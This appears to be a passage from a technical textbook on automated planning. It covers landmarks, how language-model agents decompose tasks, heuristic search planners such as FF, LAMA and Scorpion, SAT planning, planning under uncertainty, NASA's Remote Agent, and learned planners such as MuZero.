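Writing methods is laborious, but a planner can work out some subgoals from the domain model alone. These are the landmarks mentioned earlier, the facts that every plan must make true at some point. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) finds them by working backwards from the goal. In the migration, only the erase action can make A empty, and it requires "B checked", so "B checked" is a landmark. Only the check action can make that fact true, and it requires data on both servers, so those two facts are also landmarks. If several actions can produce a fact, only the preconditions they all share count as landmarks.

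This procedure misses some landmarks. To test a fact that doesn't hold at the start, a planner could remove every action that makes it true and check whether the task still has a plan. If no plan remains, the fact is a landmark. But proving that no plan exists can be as hard as planning, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that identifying landmarks is PSPACE-complete.

The planner also needs the order in which to reach the landmarks. Some orders are unavoidable, such as "B checked" before "A empty". Others are only *reasonable*, meaning that an agent that reversed them would have to undo its work and then redo it.

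Reasonable orders solve the Sussman anomaly. The agent can't move A until nothing is on it, so "A clear" is a landmark. If the agent puts B on C while C is still on A, it must take B off again to clear A, so "A clear" should come before "B on C". If it puts A on B before B is on C, it must take A off again to move B, so "B on C" should come before "A on B". Following this order gives the three-move plan.

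Hoffmann and colleagues built a control loop that suggests to an existing planner which landmarks to achieve next. They tested it in eight domains. It made two versions of the FF planner faster in all eight, sometimes dramatically, and the LPG planner faster in about half. The plans usually became slightly longer.

Reasonable orders can also contradict each other, as when each of two facts seems to belong before the other. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a simple greedy algorithm that drops an order whenever it finds such a cycle. Researchers still use the same definitions, for example in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025), which applies landmarks to planning by random sampling.

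Landmarks require no extra work from the modeller, but errors in the domain model carry over to them. Landmarks also can't represent a choice. If a package can travel by either train or plane, neither "package on train" nor "package on plane" is a landmark, though a person could write a method for each.

### How language-model agents split tasks

A language model can suggest subtasks without any methods or domain model. In the simplest design, the agent asks the model for a full list up front and then works through it. For the migration, the model might write "copy the data, compare the copies, erase the original" before the agent does anything on either server.

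*ReAct*, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write a short piece of reasoning, take one action, read the result, and repeat, without first listing the subtasks. The model can respond as soon as an action fails, but every step needs a model call, and nothing makes the model consider later steps when it chooses the current one.

*ADaPT*, a method from 2023, splits a task only when necessary. The agent first tries to do the whole task. If it fails, the model breaks the task into subtasks and the agent tries each one, splitting any that fail again, up to a fixed depth. For example, an agent that can copy a small database does so without a detailed plan, but if it fails on a huge one, it can split the job into individual tables. This approach requires the agent to notice that it has failed, and the failed attempt must not have done lasting damage, so it is reasonable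 for copying a database but very risky for erasing one.

The original test scores of ReAct and ADaPT come from models several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest. The choice between planning ahead and going step by step still affects cost, however. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, describes a direct comparison on tasks that involve fetching and processing data with tools. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before each action, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

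Those tasks were well defined, which favours planning ahead. Chen and colleagues think the best approach depends on how predictable the environment is, but they say this still lacks a clean test. They also report that splitting tasks more finely doesn't always help, because the instructions for a subtask may not match what the agent needs when it reaches that subtask.

### Asking a model only for the missing methods

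An HTN planner fails if it reaches a compound task for which no method applies. If nobody wrote a method for the plane leg, for example, the planner can plan the package's trip to airport 1 but no further. ChatHTN runs as an ordinary HTN planner as long as it has a method that applies, and queries ChatGPT to fill the gap only when it has none.

ChatHTN prompts ChatGPT with the task's preconditions and effects, the current state, and the available actions. It then prompts ChatGPT again to rewrite the answer using only the names of those actions. ChatHTN puts the proposed actions at the front of its task list and continues planning.

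ChatGPT's answer can be wrong in two ways. It can include an action whose preconditions don't hold, which the planner detects when it tries to apply the action. Or all the actions can run but not achieve the task, which an ordinary HTN planner wouldn't detect because it has no separate description of what a compound task should accomplish. ChatHTN therefore adds a *verifier task* after the subtasks of every compound task. This is a dummy action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the effects the compound task should have had. After the plane leg, for example, it requires the package to be at airport 2. If it isn't, the action can't run, and the planner rejects the decomposition.

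Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to need verifier tasks even after handwritten methods. Those methods produced correct plans on their own but could go wrong when ChatGPT had supplied some of the other steps.

With these checks, ChatHTN is sound, though only relative to its domain model and the effects stated for each task.

ChatHTN is not complete, because ChatGPT may never suggest a decomposition that works. The researchers tested it on package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue, using one problem per domain that involved every task in that domain. They removed methods and gave the system up to five attempts each time. It always found a plan, but it needed all five attempts after losing one of the methods for the top-level delivery task. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed sequences of actions, and the planner rejected them all. The planner's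 checks worked in these tests, but three problems are too few to estimate how often the system would succeed elsewhere.

### Turning answers into reusable methods

ChatHTN queries the language model again each time it reaches the same gap in its methods. This is slow, and each new answer may be wrong. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends the system to learn a general method from each answer that passes verification.

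The main difficulty is knowing when the method will work again. The system works this out by *goal regression*, which starts with the desired effects and moves backwards through the actions. If *g* is the set of facts needed after an action *a*, the facts needed before it are

(*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

In words: remove what the action provides, and add what it requires. The plane leg has to end with the package at airport 2:

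| Moving back past | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|
| unload | package in plane, plane at airport 2 |
| fly | package in plane, plane at airport 1 |
| load | package at airport 1, plane at airport 1 |

The last row gives the preconditions of the new method. The system then replaces the particular package, plane and airports with variables, so the method works for any package that is at the same airport as a plane.

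Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time from the delivery and search-and-rescue domains and tested the system with GPT-4-turbo on ten random problems. Learning reduced the number of calls to the model, and the system solved as many problems as before, and sometimes more. It still did badly when the missing method was for the top-level task, because the model had to write the whole plan, which could exceed 70 actions.

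The learned methods were also rigid because each was a fixed sequence of actions. A method learned from rescuing two survivors at a location could rescue exactly two. A person would write a method that rescues one survivor and repeats until no survivors are left.

In a newer version of the system, the model's answers can include compound tasks. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) tested this version in four domains, starting with no methods. When the system learned only while solving the test problems, it failed on the medium and large problems in two domains because it hit a limit of 30 requests to the model. The model occasionally proposed steps that completed the current subtask but made a later one impossible. Verifier tasks can't catch this mistake when it happens, because the current subtask did succeed.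 The planner finds the dead end only later, and must then backtrack and make more requests to the model.

Practising first worked better. The model solved tiny problems, a program checked the solutions, and the system learned methods for the simplest subtasks before moving on to the tasks that contain them. These methods carried over to much larger problems. The practice itself used tokens, though, and in the two easier domains this approach used more tokens overall than learning while solving the actual problems.

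### Giving each subtask its own context

A language model carrying out a long task usually works from one growing record of everything it has done. When an agent planning a trip starts looking for a hotel, that record may already contain pages of irrelevant flight searches. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task-Decoupled Planning, which gives each subtask its own record.

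A *supervisor* first splits the task into a graph that shows which subtasks depend on which. Once everything a subtask depends on is complete, a *planner* writes a short plan for it and an *executor* carries the plan out. Both see only the description of the subtask, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and what the agent has done so far on this subtask. If something goes wrong, the planner changes only the plan for that subtask. After each batch of subtasks, the system checks whether the graph still makes sense and can add, remove or rewrite the remaining subtasks. The same language model fills all three roles through prompting, with no extra training.

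In one example, a traveller wants to visit two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The agent picks the cities, then searches for flights and hotels in separate subtasks. When it finds no return flight from Peoria on the right day, it looks for other transport without changing the hotel search.

Li and colleagues compared the system with ReAct, Plan-and-Act (which revises its overall plan as it goes), and an agent that writes one plan and never changes it. They used 120 trip-planning tasks from TravelPlanner, 100 HotpotQA questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and 100 simulated science experiments from ScienceWorld.

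| Model and measure | ReAct | Fixed plan | Plan-and-Act | Task-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | | | | |
| Trips: user's constraints met | 15% | 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Trips: all constraints met | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 72% | 55% | 57% | 73% |
| Experiments: average score | 58.3 | 39.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Trips: user's constraints met | 15% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
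| Trips: all constraints met | 0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Questions answered correctly | 73% | 61% | 48% | 69% |
| Experiments: average score | 50.6 | 38.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 |

Separate contexts clearly beat a fixed plan on the questions and experiments, but the results are close to ReAct's. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system leads ReAct by only one question out of 100. More impressively, it wrote 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act on the questions and 70–75% fewer on the experiments. Li and colleagues don't give the same comparison for ReAct, which would be more informative because ReAct is the stronger baseline.

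The trip-planning results show the limits of keeping subtasks separate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system met over twice as many of the user's constraints as its rivals, yet only one trip in 120 met every constraint. The other systems did about as badly, so separate contexts probably weren't the cause, though they didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But some subtasks will still affect one another however good the model is. If the traveller takes a more expensive train home from Peoria, less money is left for hotels, and the hotel search can't account for that unless the supervisor passes it on.

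### Checking a decomposition

Suppose an agent splits the migration into "transfer the data", "make sure everything is fine" and "clean up". A person might know what this means, but the agent can't tell when "make sure everything is fine" is finished. Each subtask needs an end state that a program can check, which also makes verifier tasks possible. This version is better:

| Subtask | End state | Depends on |
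|---|---|---|
| copy | data on B | nothing |
| check | B checked | copy |
| erase | A empty | check |

The dependencies in the last column matter as much as the end states. If the erase subtask's dependency were missing, a system that starts every subtask as soon as it is ready would start erasing immediately, perhaps before the copy had finished. Leaving out a dependency is the same mistake as leaving out a precondition, and just as easy to make. Unnecessary dependencies are much less dangerous, since they only make the agent wait.

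Finally, the subtasks together have to achieve the goal. An agent can check this by going through them in order, adding the facts in each end state and removing any that a later subtask makes false. The facts that remain must include the whole goal. In the Sussman anomaly, "put A on B" followed by "put B on C" fails this test, because the agent has to take A off B to complete the second subtask. An agent that only checks whether each subtask was completed would report success even though A is back on the table.

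Constraints on the whole task need the same treatment. A flight search and a hotel search can both succeed, but the flight and hotel they find may cost $2,100 together. The supervisor should either give each search a share of the $1,900 budget or add a final subtask that checks the total before the agent books anything.

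## Finding a plan by search

Splitting up a goal makes the search smaller, but a planner still has to find the actions for each part. The simplest method is *blind search*, which uses no information about which states are closer to the goal. It generates every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

This works for the database migration, which has only four reachable states. It stops working quickly as tasks grow. Suppose one truck has to deliver ten packages among ten locations. The truck can be at any of the 10 locations, and each package can be at one of them or in the truck, so the number of states is

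10 × 11¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹

At a million states a second, a computer would need three days to check them all, and storing them at ten bytes each would take 2.6 terabytes. An eleventh package would multiply both by eleven. Yet a person could write a valid plan in a minute: drive round once to collect the packages and again to drop them off.

### Greedy best-first search and A*

A *heuristic* is an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal, written *h*(*s*). It lets a planner look at promising states first. *Greedy best-first search* relies on the heuristic alone:

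1. Put the initial state on a waiting list.
2. Take the state with the lowest *h* off the list.
3. If it is a goal state, return the actions that led to it.
4. Otherwise *expand* it, which means generating every state one action away. Put the new ones on the list and go back to step 2.

*A** (pronounced "A star") changes only the second step. It takes the state with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the lowest known cost of reaching that state, so it counts both the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining.

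Suppose the company can move its data over the public internet or over a private link. The internet route takes one hour to set up and nine hours to transfer the data. The private link takes two hours to set up and three hours to transfer the data. The heuristic underestimates the time remaining after setup for the internet route, giving one hour instead of nine. For the private link, it correctly estimates three hours.

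Greedy search picks the internet because one is less than three, reaches the goal and returns a ten-hour plan. A* goes further:

| State taken off the list | States added, with *g* + *h* |
|---|---|
| start | internet ready, 1 + 1 = 2; private link ready, 2 + 3 = 5 |
| internet ready | data moved, 10 + 0 = 10 |
| private link ready | data moved, 5 + 0 = 5, which replaces the 10 |
| data moved | none, because this is the goal |

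A* finds the ten-hour plan first but doesn't return it, because the private link is still on the list with a lower total. It returns the five-hour plan instead.

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns an optimal plan. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a plan of cost *C*, although a plan of lower cost *C*′ exists. Some state on the lower-cost plan must still be on the waiting list, with the lowest-cost path to it already known. For that state, *g* is at most the plan's cost up to that point, and *h* is at most its cost from there on, so *g* + *h* is at most *C*′. That is less than *C*, so A* would have taken this state off the list first. The argument requires A* to put a state back on the list whenever it finds a lower-cost path to it.

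The guarantee does not hold if the heuristic overestimates. If the heuristic had put the remaining time for the private link at nine hours, the link's total would have been 2 + 9 = 11 hours, and A* would have returned the ten-hour plan.

Pereira and colleagues show that the heuristic is admissible by proving two simpler properties, that the estimate is zero in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Along any plan, the estimate must then fall to zero in steps no larger than the action costs, so it can't have started above the plan's total cost. This avoids having to compare the heuristic with the best plan from every state.

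A heuristic that is zero everywhere is also admissible, but it makes A* a blind search. Even with a good heuristic, A* has to do a lot of work to rule out every better plan before it returns one. Greedy search skips that work, so planners often use it when any valid plan will do.

### The delete relaxation

A planner for arbitrary domains has to derive its heuristic from the domain model. One of the most successful ways to do this is the *delete relaxation*, which ignores the delete effects of actions. Once a fact is true, it stays true, which makes planning much easier.

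Suppose a truck starts at A. Package 1 has to go from A to B, and package 2 from B to A. The planner repeatedly applies every action it can, and adds the new facts in layers:

| Layer | New facts | Actions that add them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck at A, package 1 at A, package 2 at B | none |
| 1 | truck at B, package 1 in truck | drive to B, load package 1 |
| 2 | package 1 at B, package 2 in truck | unload package 1, load package 2 |
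| 3 | package 2 at A | unload package 2 |

It then works backwards from the goal and picks one action for each fact it needs. Package 2 can only get to A if the agent unloads it there. This requires the package to be in the truck, which requires loading it at B, which requires driving to B. Getting package 1 to B requires loading it, the same drive, and unloading it. The relaxed plan therefore has five actions:

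⟨load 1, drive to B, unload 1, load 2, unload 2 at A⟩

The last action is possible because the truck still counts as being at A after driving to B. In the real problem, the truck has to drive back, so the shortest plan has six actions.

The number of actions in this relaxed plan is the *FF heuristic*. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011; first published in 2001) compares it with the heuristic of an earlier planner, HSP, which estimates the number of actions needed for each goal fact separately and adds up the results. In the truck example, HSP counts the drive to B twice, which happens to make up for the missing drive back, so it gets the right answer of six. But if ten packages all have to go from B to A, HSP counts the outward drive ten times and estimates 30 actions. The real plan has 22, and the FF heuristic gives 21.

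Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the length of the shortest relaxed plan would be an admissible heuristic for minimizing the number of actions. But Bylander proved that finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses one that it can find in polynomial time. This plan may be longer than necessary, so the heuristic can overestimate and doesn't guarantee optimal plans.

The relaxation can also detect *dead ends*, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. If a state has no relaxed plan, it has no real plan either. In the faulty migration model, where erase has no preconditions, erasing A first leaves neither server with the data. No action can restore it, even when the planner ignores deletions, so FF discards the resulting state.

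The relaxation misses other dead ends, which depend on things running out. In a test domain called Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path and collects spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. With deletions ignored, one spanner can tighten every nut, so a worker who has left too many spanners behind still seems close to finishing. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran greedy search on 90 Spanner tasks and solved 30 with the FF heuristic, the same number as with no guidance. Over all eight of their domains, the FF heuristic raised the number of tasks solved from 120 to 243 out of 720, and heuristics written by a language model raised it further.

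The original FF planner first searched outwards from its current state for the nearest state with a lower estimate, moved there, and repeated this until it reached the goal. To save time, it considered only *helpful actions*, roughly those that could begin a relaxed plan. This method can get stuck because it never backtracks. When that happened, FF started from scratch with greedy best-first search. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that the first method, without the restriction to helpful actions, always succeeds if a task has no dead ends. They also proved that checking a task for dead ends is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so it was sensible to try the first method and fall back if it failed. FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 planning competition.

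### Fast Downward, LAMA and Scorpion

Many later planners build on Fast Downward, which won the main satisficing track of the 2004 competition. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011; first published in 2006) describes how the planner first translates the PDDL, then works out how the parts of the task depend on each other, and finally searches for a plan.

The translation replaces groups of true-or-false facts with variables that can have several values. Helmert's example has two packages, three cars and a truck in two cities. STRIPS describes it with 35 facts, such as "package 1 at C" and "package 1 in truck". These facts have 2³⁵ combinations, about 34 billion, but most are impossible, such as those that put a package in several places at once. Fast Downward detects that each package or vehicle can be in only one place at a time and uses one variable for each one's location.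 These six variables have only 11,616 combinations.

They also make it clearer which parts of the task depend on others. A package can move only if a vehicle is in the right place, while vehicles can move regardless of the packages. Fast Downward's own heuristic uses these dependencies to estimate the steps a package needs, including those that bring vehicles to it. When two things depend on each other, the heuristic ignores some preconditions to break the cycle, which makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't make the plan invalid.

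LAMA adds landmarks to Fast Downward. One of its two heuristics ranks states higher when the plan has already reached many landmarks, and the other is a version of the FF heuristic. Each heuristic has its own list of states waiting to be explored, and the search alternates between the lists so that it can still make progress when one heuristic is misleading. Extra lists hold the states reached by actions that either heuristic marks as useful. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than before, it takes the next thousand states from these extra lists.

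LAMA starts with greedy search to find a valid plan quickly. It then looks for lower-cost plans with *weighted A**, which ranks states by *g* + *w* · *h*. A high weight *w* makes the search behave more like greedy search, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary A*. Each time LAMA finds a better plan, it restarts the search with a lower weight, so an agent can stop it at any point and use the best plan so far.

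*The LAMA Planner* reports that, surprisingly, the version of the FF heuristic that took action costs into account did significantly worse than the one that only counted actions. A planner that gives too much weight to low-cost actions may never finish a plan, and in a domain where most actions cost nothing, an estimate of cost alone gives almost no guidance. Landmarks made up for much of this weakness. LAMA won the satisficing track of the International Planning Competition in 2008. When the organisers ran it as a baseline in 2023, only three entrants beat it in the satisficing track and none did in the track for speed, according to Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*.

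Scorpion, another extension of Fast Downward, looks for optimal plans, so it needs *admissible* heuristics, which never overestimate the distance to the goal. It gets them from simplified copies of the task called *abstractions*. A common kind is a *projection*, which keeps a few variables and drops the rest. In the task with ten packages, keeping only the truck and one package leaves 110 states. The planner can search all of them in advance and store the distance from each to the goal. Dropping variables never makes the goal harder to reach, so these distances are admissible.

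One projection ignores most of the task, so Scorpion combines many. In the example with two packages, the projection that keeps the truck and package 1 gives a cost of 3 (load, drive, unload). The projection with the truck and package 2 gives 4 (drive, load, drive, unload). Their sum, 7, exceeds the real cost of 6 because both count the drive to B. *Cost partitioning* avoids this by dividing each action's cost among the projections. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) explains that the sum then never exceeds the real cost.

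Scorpion uses *saturated* cost partitioning. The first projection receives only as much of each action's cost as it needs to keep its estimates, and the next projection gets what is left. Here the order matters:

| Method | Package 1 | Package 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| full costs for both | 3 | 4 | 7 (too high) |
| package 1 first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| package 2 first | 2 | 4 | 6 (exact) |

If the projection for package 1 goes first, it uses up the cost of driving in both directions, because from some states the truck may have to drive back to fetch the package. The projection for package 2 is then left with only the cost of loading and unloading. *Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning* (Seipp et al., 2020) found that a single order often can't give good estimates for every state. It computes estimates using several orders and takes the highest for each state, which is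 still admissible.

Larger projections give better estimates, but their size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Planners normally search for a good set of projections separately for each task. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write a program that chooses them for a whole domain. Better estimates also tend to take longer to compute (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026, *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*), so a crude heuristic can perform better by checking far more states in the same time.

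This work has improved optimal planning less than one might expect. In the 2023 competition, which allowed 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, blind search solved 50 tasks and Scorpion solved 74. The winner, Ragnarok, which combines several search methods, solved 77. Tasks become exponentially harder as they grow, so a planner that is a thousand times faster may solve only slightly larger ones.

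### Planning as satisfiability

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced a different approach in 1992. It turns the planning task into a logical formula and gives it to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true.

The planner first fixes the length of the plan. For a migration with four facts, three possible actions and three steps, it creates one variable for each fact at each of the four points in time, and one for each action at each step, which makes 16 + 9 = 25 variables. It then writes the rules into the formula. For example, the agent can erase A in step 3 only if "B checked" is true after step 2. Another rule is that a fact can change only if an action changes it. If the solver finds values that satisfy every rule, the plan consists of the actions whose variables are true.

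The planner tries a length of one, then two, then three. The first two formulas have no solution, and the third gives ⟨copy, check, erase⟩. If the formulas allow only one action per step, the first plan the planner finds is a shortest one. If the task has no plan, the planner keeps trying longer lengths until it reaches a limit.

Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that general progress on SAT solvers would make research on planning methods superfluous. FF's success a year later suggested otherwise, and heuristic search has been more common since then. SAT-based planners still compete, though, particularly on hierarchical tasks.

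### What the guarantees cover

Greedy best-first search and A* are both sound, and they are complete if the heuristic never rules out a state that has a plan. A* also returns optimal plans if its heuristic is admissible. These guarantees hold only within the domain model, and completeness also assumes unlimited time and memory.

In practice, memory often runs out first, because the search has to store every state it has found. Running out of memory doesn't show whether a plan exists, so an agent should distinguish a search that ran out of memory or time from one that found that no plan exists. If no plan exists, the agent might be justified in telling the user that the job is impossible. If the search only ran out of memory or time, the agent can try a faster planner or a smaller task.

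Mistakes in the model can go unnoticed for years, even in well-studied tasks. When Pereira and colleagues added automatic checks to their planner, they found that one training task from the 2023 competition placed a robot on a floor tile but marked that tile as free. A valid plan could therefore move a second robot onto the occupied tile.

### Planning under uncertainty

The guarantees also depend on the classical assumptions. Planners that allow for uncertain outcomes or a partly hidden state have to find more than a fixed sequence of actions.

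*Contingent planning* handles a hidden state by producing a plan with branches. The agent copies the data, checks it, and then either erases A or copies again, depending on the result. The planner tracks a *belief state*, the set of all states the agent might be in, rather than a single state. This takes a lot of computation because there are far more belief states than states. Four facts allow 16 states but 65,535 belief states, and ten facts allow about 10³⁰⁸ belief states. The plan can also grow quickly, since ten checks with two possible results each can lead to 1,024 branches. If the agent can't check anything, it needs a single sequence that works from every possible initial state, and such a sequence may not exist.

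*Probabilistic planning* gives each outcome a probability and looks for a policy with the lowest expected cost. If *V*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s*, then

*V*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [ cost(*a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′) ]

In words, the agent takes the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average cost of what follows. Suppose copying takes three hours and, as before, breaks off in one run out of fifty, but the agent can tell when this happens and start again. The expected time to get a complete copy is then *V* = 3 + 0.02 · *V*, so *V* is about 3.06 hours.

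That equation is easy to solve for one state. For a whole task, a simple planner repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. In the task with ten packages, each pass would cover 2.6 × 10¹¹ states. Better methods concentrate on the states that a good policy is likely to reach. When the state is also hidden, the planner has to work with probabilities over all the states.

A common shortcut is to pretend that the agent can choose an action's outcome. *All-outcomes determinization* splits each uncertain action into several certain ones, such as "copy successfully" and "copy and break off". *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) describes a planner for business processes at the software company SAP that removes uncertain actions this way and then computes the ordinary FF heuristic.

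The shortcut makes the estimates far too optimistic when success is unlikely. Restoring a backup that works one time in a hundred looks just as good as restoring a reliable one. This is tolerable in a heuristic, because the search can still consider the bad outcomes. Carrying out a plan made this way is much riskier, especially if a bad outcome is irreversible.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a planning program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, for parts of one week. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. With Remote Agent, they sent goals, and the software worked out the commands on board.

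Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the Remote Agent's main parts. A planner used a written model of the spacecraft to search for a plan. An executive broke each activity in the plan into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model, identified faults and suggested repairs. The planner went beyond classical planning because its activities had flexible durations and could run at the same time. But like a classical planner, it depended on people to describe the spacecraft correctly in advance.

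It also had very little computing power by modern standards. The whole system had 32 megabytes of memory and could use up to 45% of a 20 MHz processor.

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. The team had prepared simulated faults, including a camera switch stuck on. The original plan required switching the camera off. When that failed, the planner had to produce a new plan that left the camera on.

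A real fault appeared the next morning. According to SpaceDaily, the first sign was that Remote Agent didn't command the ion engine to shut down when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and most of the software was still running, but the executive had stopped sending commands. By then, the experiment had met 70% of its objectives.

The fault was in the executive, not in the plan or the planner. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace it to two parts of the executive that ran at the same time. The code for these parts lacked a *critical section*, a stretch that other parts of a program can't interrupt. With unlucky timing, each part ended up waiting forever for a signal that only the other could send.

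The team found the cause the same day. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible causes. The engineers wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to install it, because there was too little time to test it and the fault was very unlikely to happen again. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour experiment, which ran that Friday and met the remaining 30% of the objectives.

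The fault depended on such precise timing that more than 300 hours of testing the complete system had failed to reveal it. Yet two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive with a *model checker*, a program that goes through every state software can reach, including every order in which its parts might run. This is essentially blind search with an error as the goal. It was practical because they had first simplified about 3,000 lines of code into a model that typically had 3,000 to 200,000 states, which the checker could explore in 20 seconds or less.

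## How trained models produce plans

A search planner starts from scratch on every task, so planning its thousandth database migration takes as long as planning its first. A trained model can draw on what it learned from earlier tasks. It can be a policy that picks each action directly, a model of the world that guides a search, or a language model that writes the plan as text.

### Policies

A neural network policy takes a description of the current state and gives each action a probability. In *imitation learning*, the network learns to predict the choices of an expert, such as a person or a classical planner. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training raises the probability of actions that led to higher rewards.

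Whether an agent learns from penalties or by imitation, most of the planning happens during training. Suppose an agent practises moving data between servers in a simulator that penalises lost data. At first it sometimes erases the source server before copying the data, and each penalty makes it less likely to erase in that state. The trained agent copies first, without working out what would happen if it didn't. This is fast, but only reliable in states similar to those in training. An agent that learned by imitation may not handle a broken copy correctly if the expert it imitated never had one.

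*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) shows roughly how much time a policy can save compared with tree search. The paper uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. On the paper's hardest levels, a policy solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours.

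An ordinary network has a fixed input size, but PDDL tasks vary in their number of objects. *Graph networks* handle this by treating objects as points and facts as links between them, and applying the same calculation at every point. A network trained on deliveries of five packages can then run on deliveries of fifty. However, information moves only one link per layer, so the network may miss a connection between distant objects.

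A network can also learn a heuristic for greedy search or A* instead of a policy. A bad heuristic can slow the search down or lead to a less efficient plan, but the plan is still valid because the search only applies actions whose preconditions hold, a check that a policy doesn't make on its own.

### MuZero's loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but it needed the exact rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learned its own model of each game and searched with that instead.

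MuZero has three trained parts. The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a *value*, which is the total reward it expects from there on. They work together in a loop:

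1. Turn the current observation into a hidden state.
2. Run many *simulations*. Each one follows a sequence of imagined actions until it reaches a new hidden state, estimates that state's value, and updates the average value of the actions that led there.
3. Choose a real action, with probabilities proportional to how often the simulations tried each one.
4. Store what happened.
5. Train on stored games. Starting from a past position, predict five actions ahead, and adjust all three parts so that the predicted rewards and values match what happened and the policy matches the results of the search.

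The second step is *Monte Carlo tree search*. It has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. In simplified form, it picks the action with the highest score

*q* + 1.25 · *p* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *q* is the action's average value so far (zero if untried), *p* is its probability under the policy, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of the current simulation.

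Suppose a half-trained policy for the migration gives erase a probability of 60% and copy 40%. Looking ahead gives a value of 0.1 after erasing and 0.7 after copying. The first six simulations go as follows:

| Simulation | Score for erase | Score for copy | Action tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | erase |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | copy |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.13 | copy |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.03 | copy |
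| 5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | copy |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.94 | erase |

After ten simulations, the search has tried copying eight times and erasing twice. Training then moves the policy from 60% erase towards 20%, so the next search starts from a better policy and wastes fewer simulations. If the agent chose actions in proportion to these counts, it would still erase one time in five. Choosing this way is useful for exploring a game, but on a real server the agent should take the action with the highest count.

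With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without knowing the rules. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but it matched a search that used the true rules even when both had ten seconds. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played these games well using the policy alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

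MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble the real game, because training only tests the predicted rewards, values and policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this among the main reasons MuZero mattered, because it means a model can be useful for planning without predicting every pixel. The drawback is that people can't read the learned model the way they can read PDDL. If it wrongly predicts that erasing is safe, they can't find the error by looking for a missing precondition.

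### Planning towards a picture

Recent robots search with learned models too. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system of the same name, which takes a photograph of the finished task as its goal. One network turns camera images into numerical features, and another predicts how those features will change if the robot makes a given movement. The system samples many short sequences of movements, predicts where each one leads, and keeps those that end closest to the features of the goal image. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. Unlike MuZero, it needs no reward, so one trained model can work towards any goal that a camera can show.

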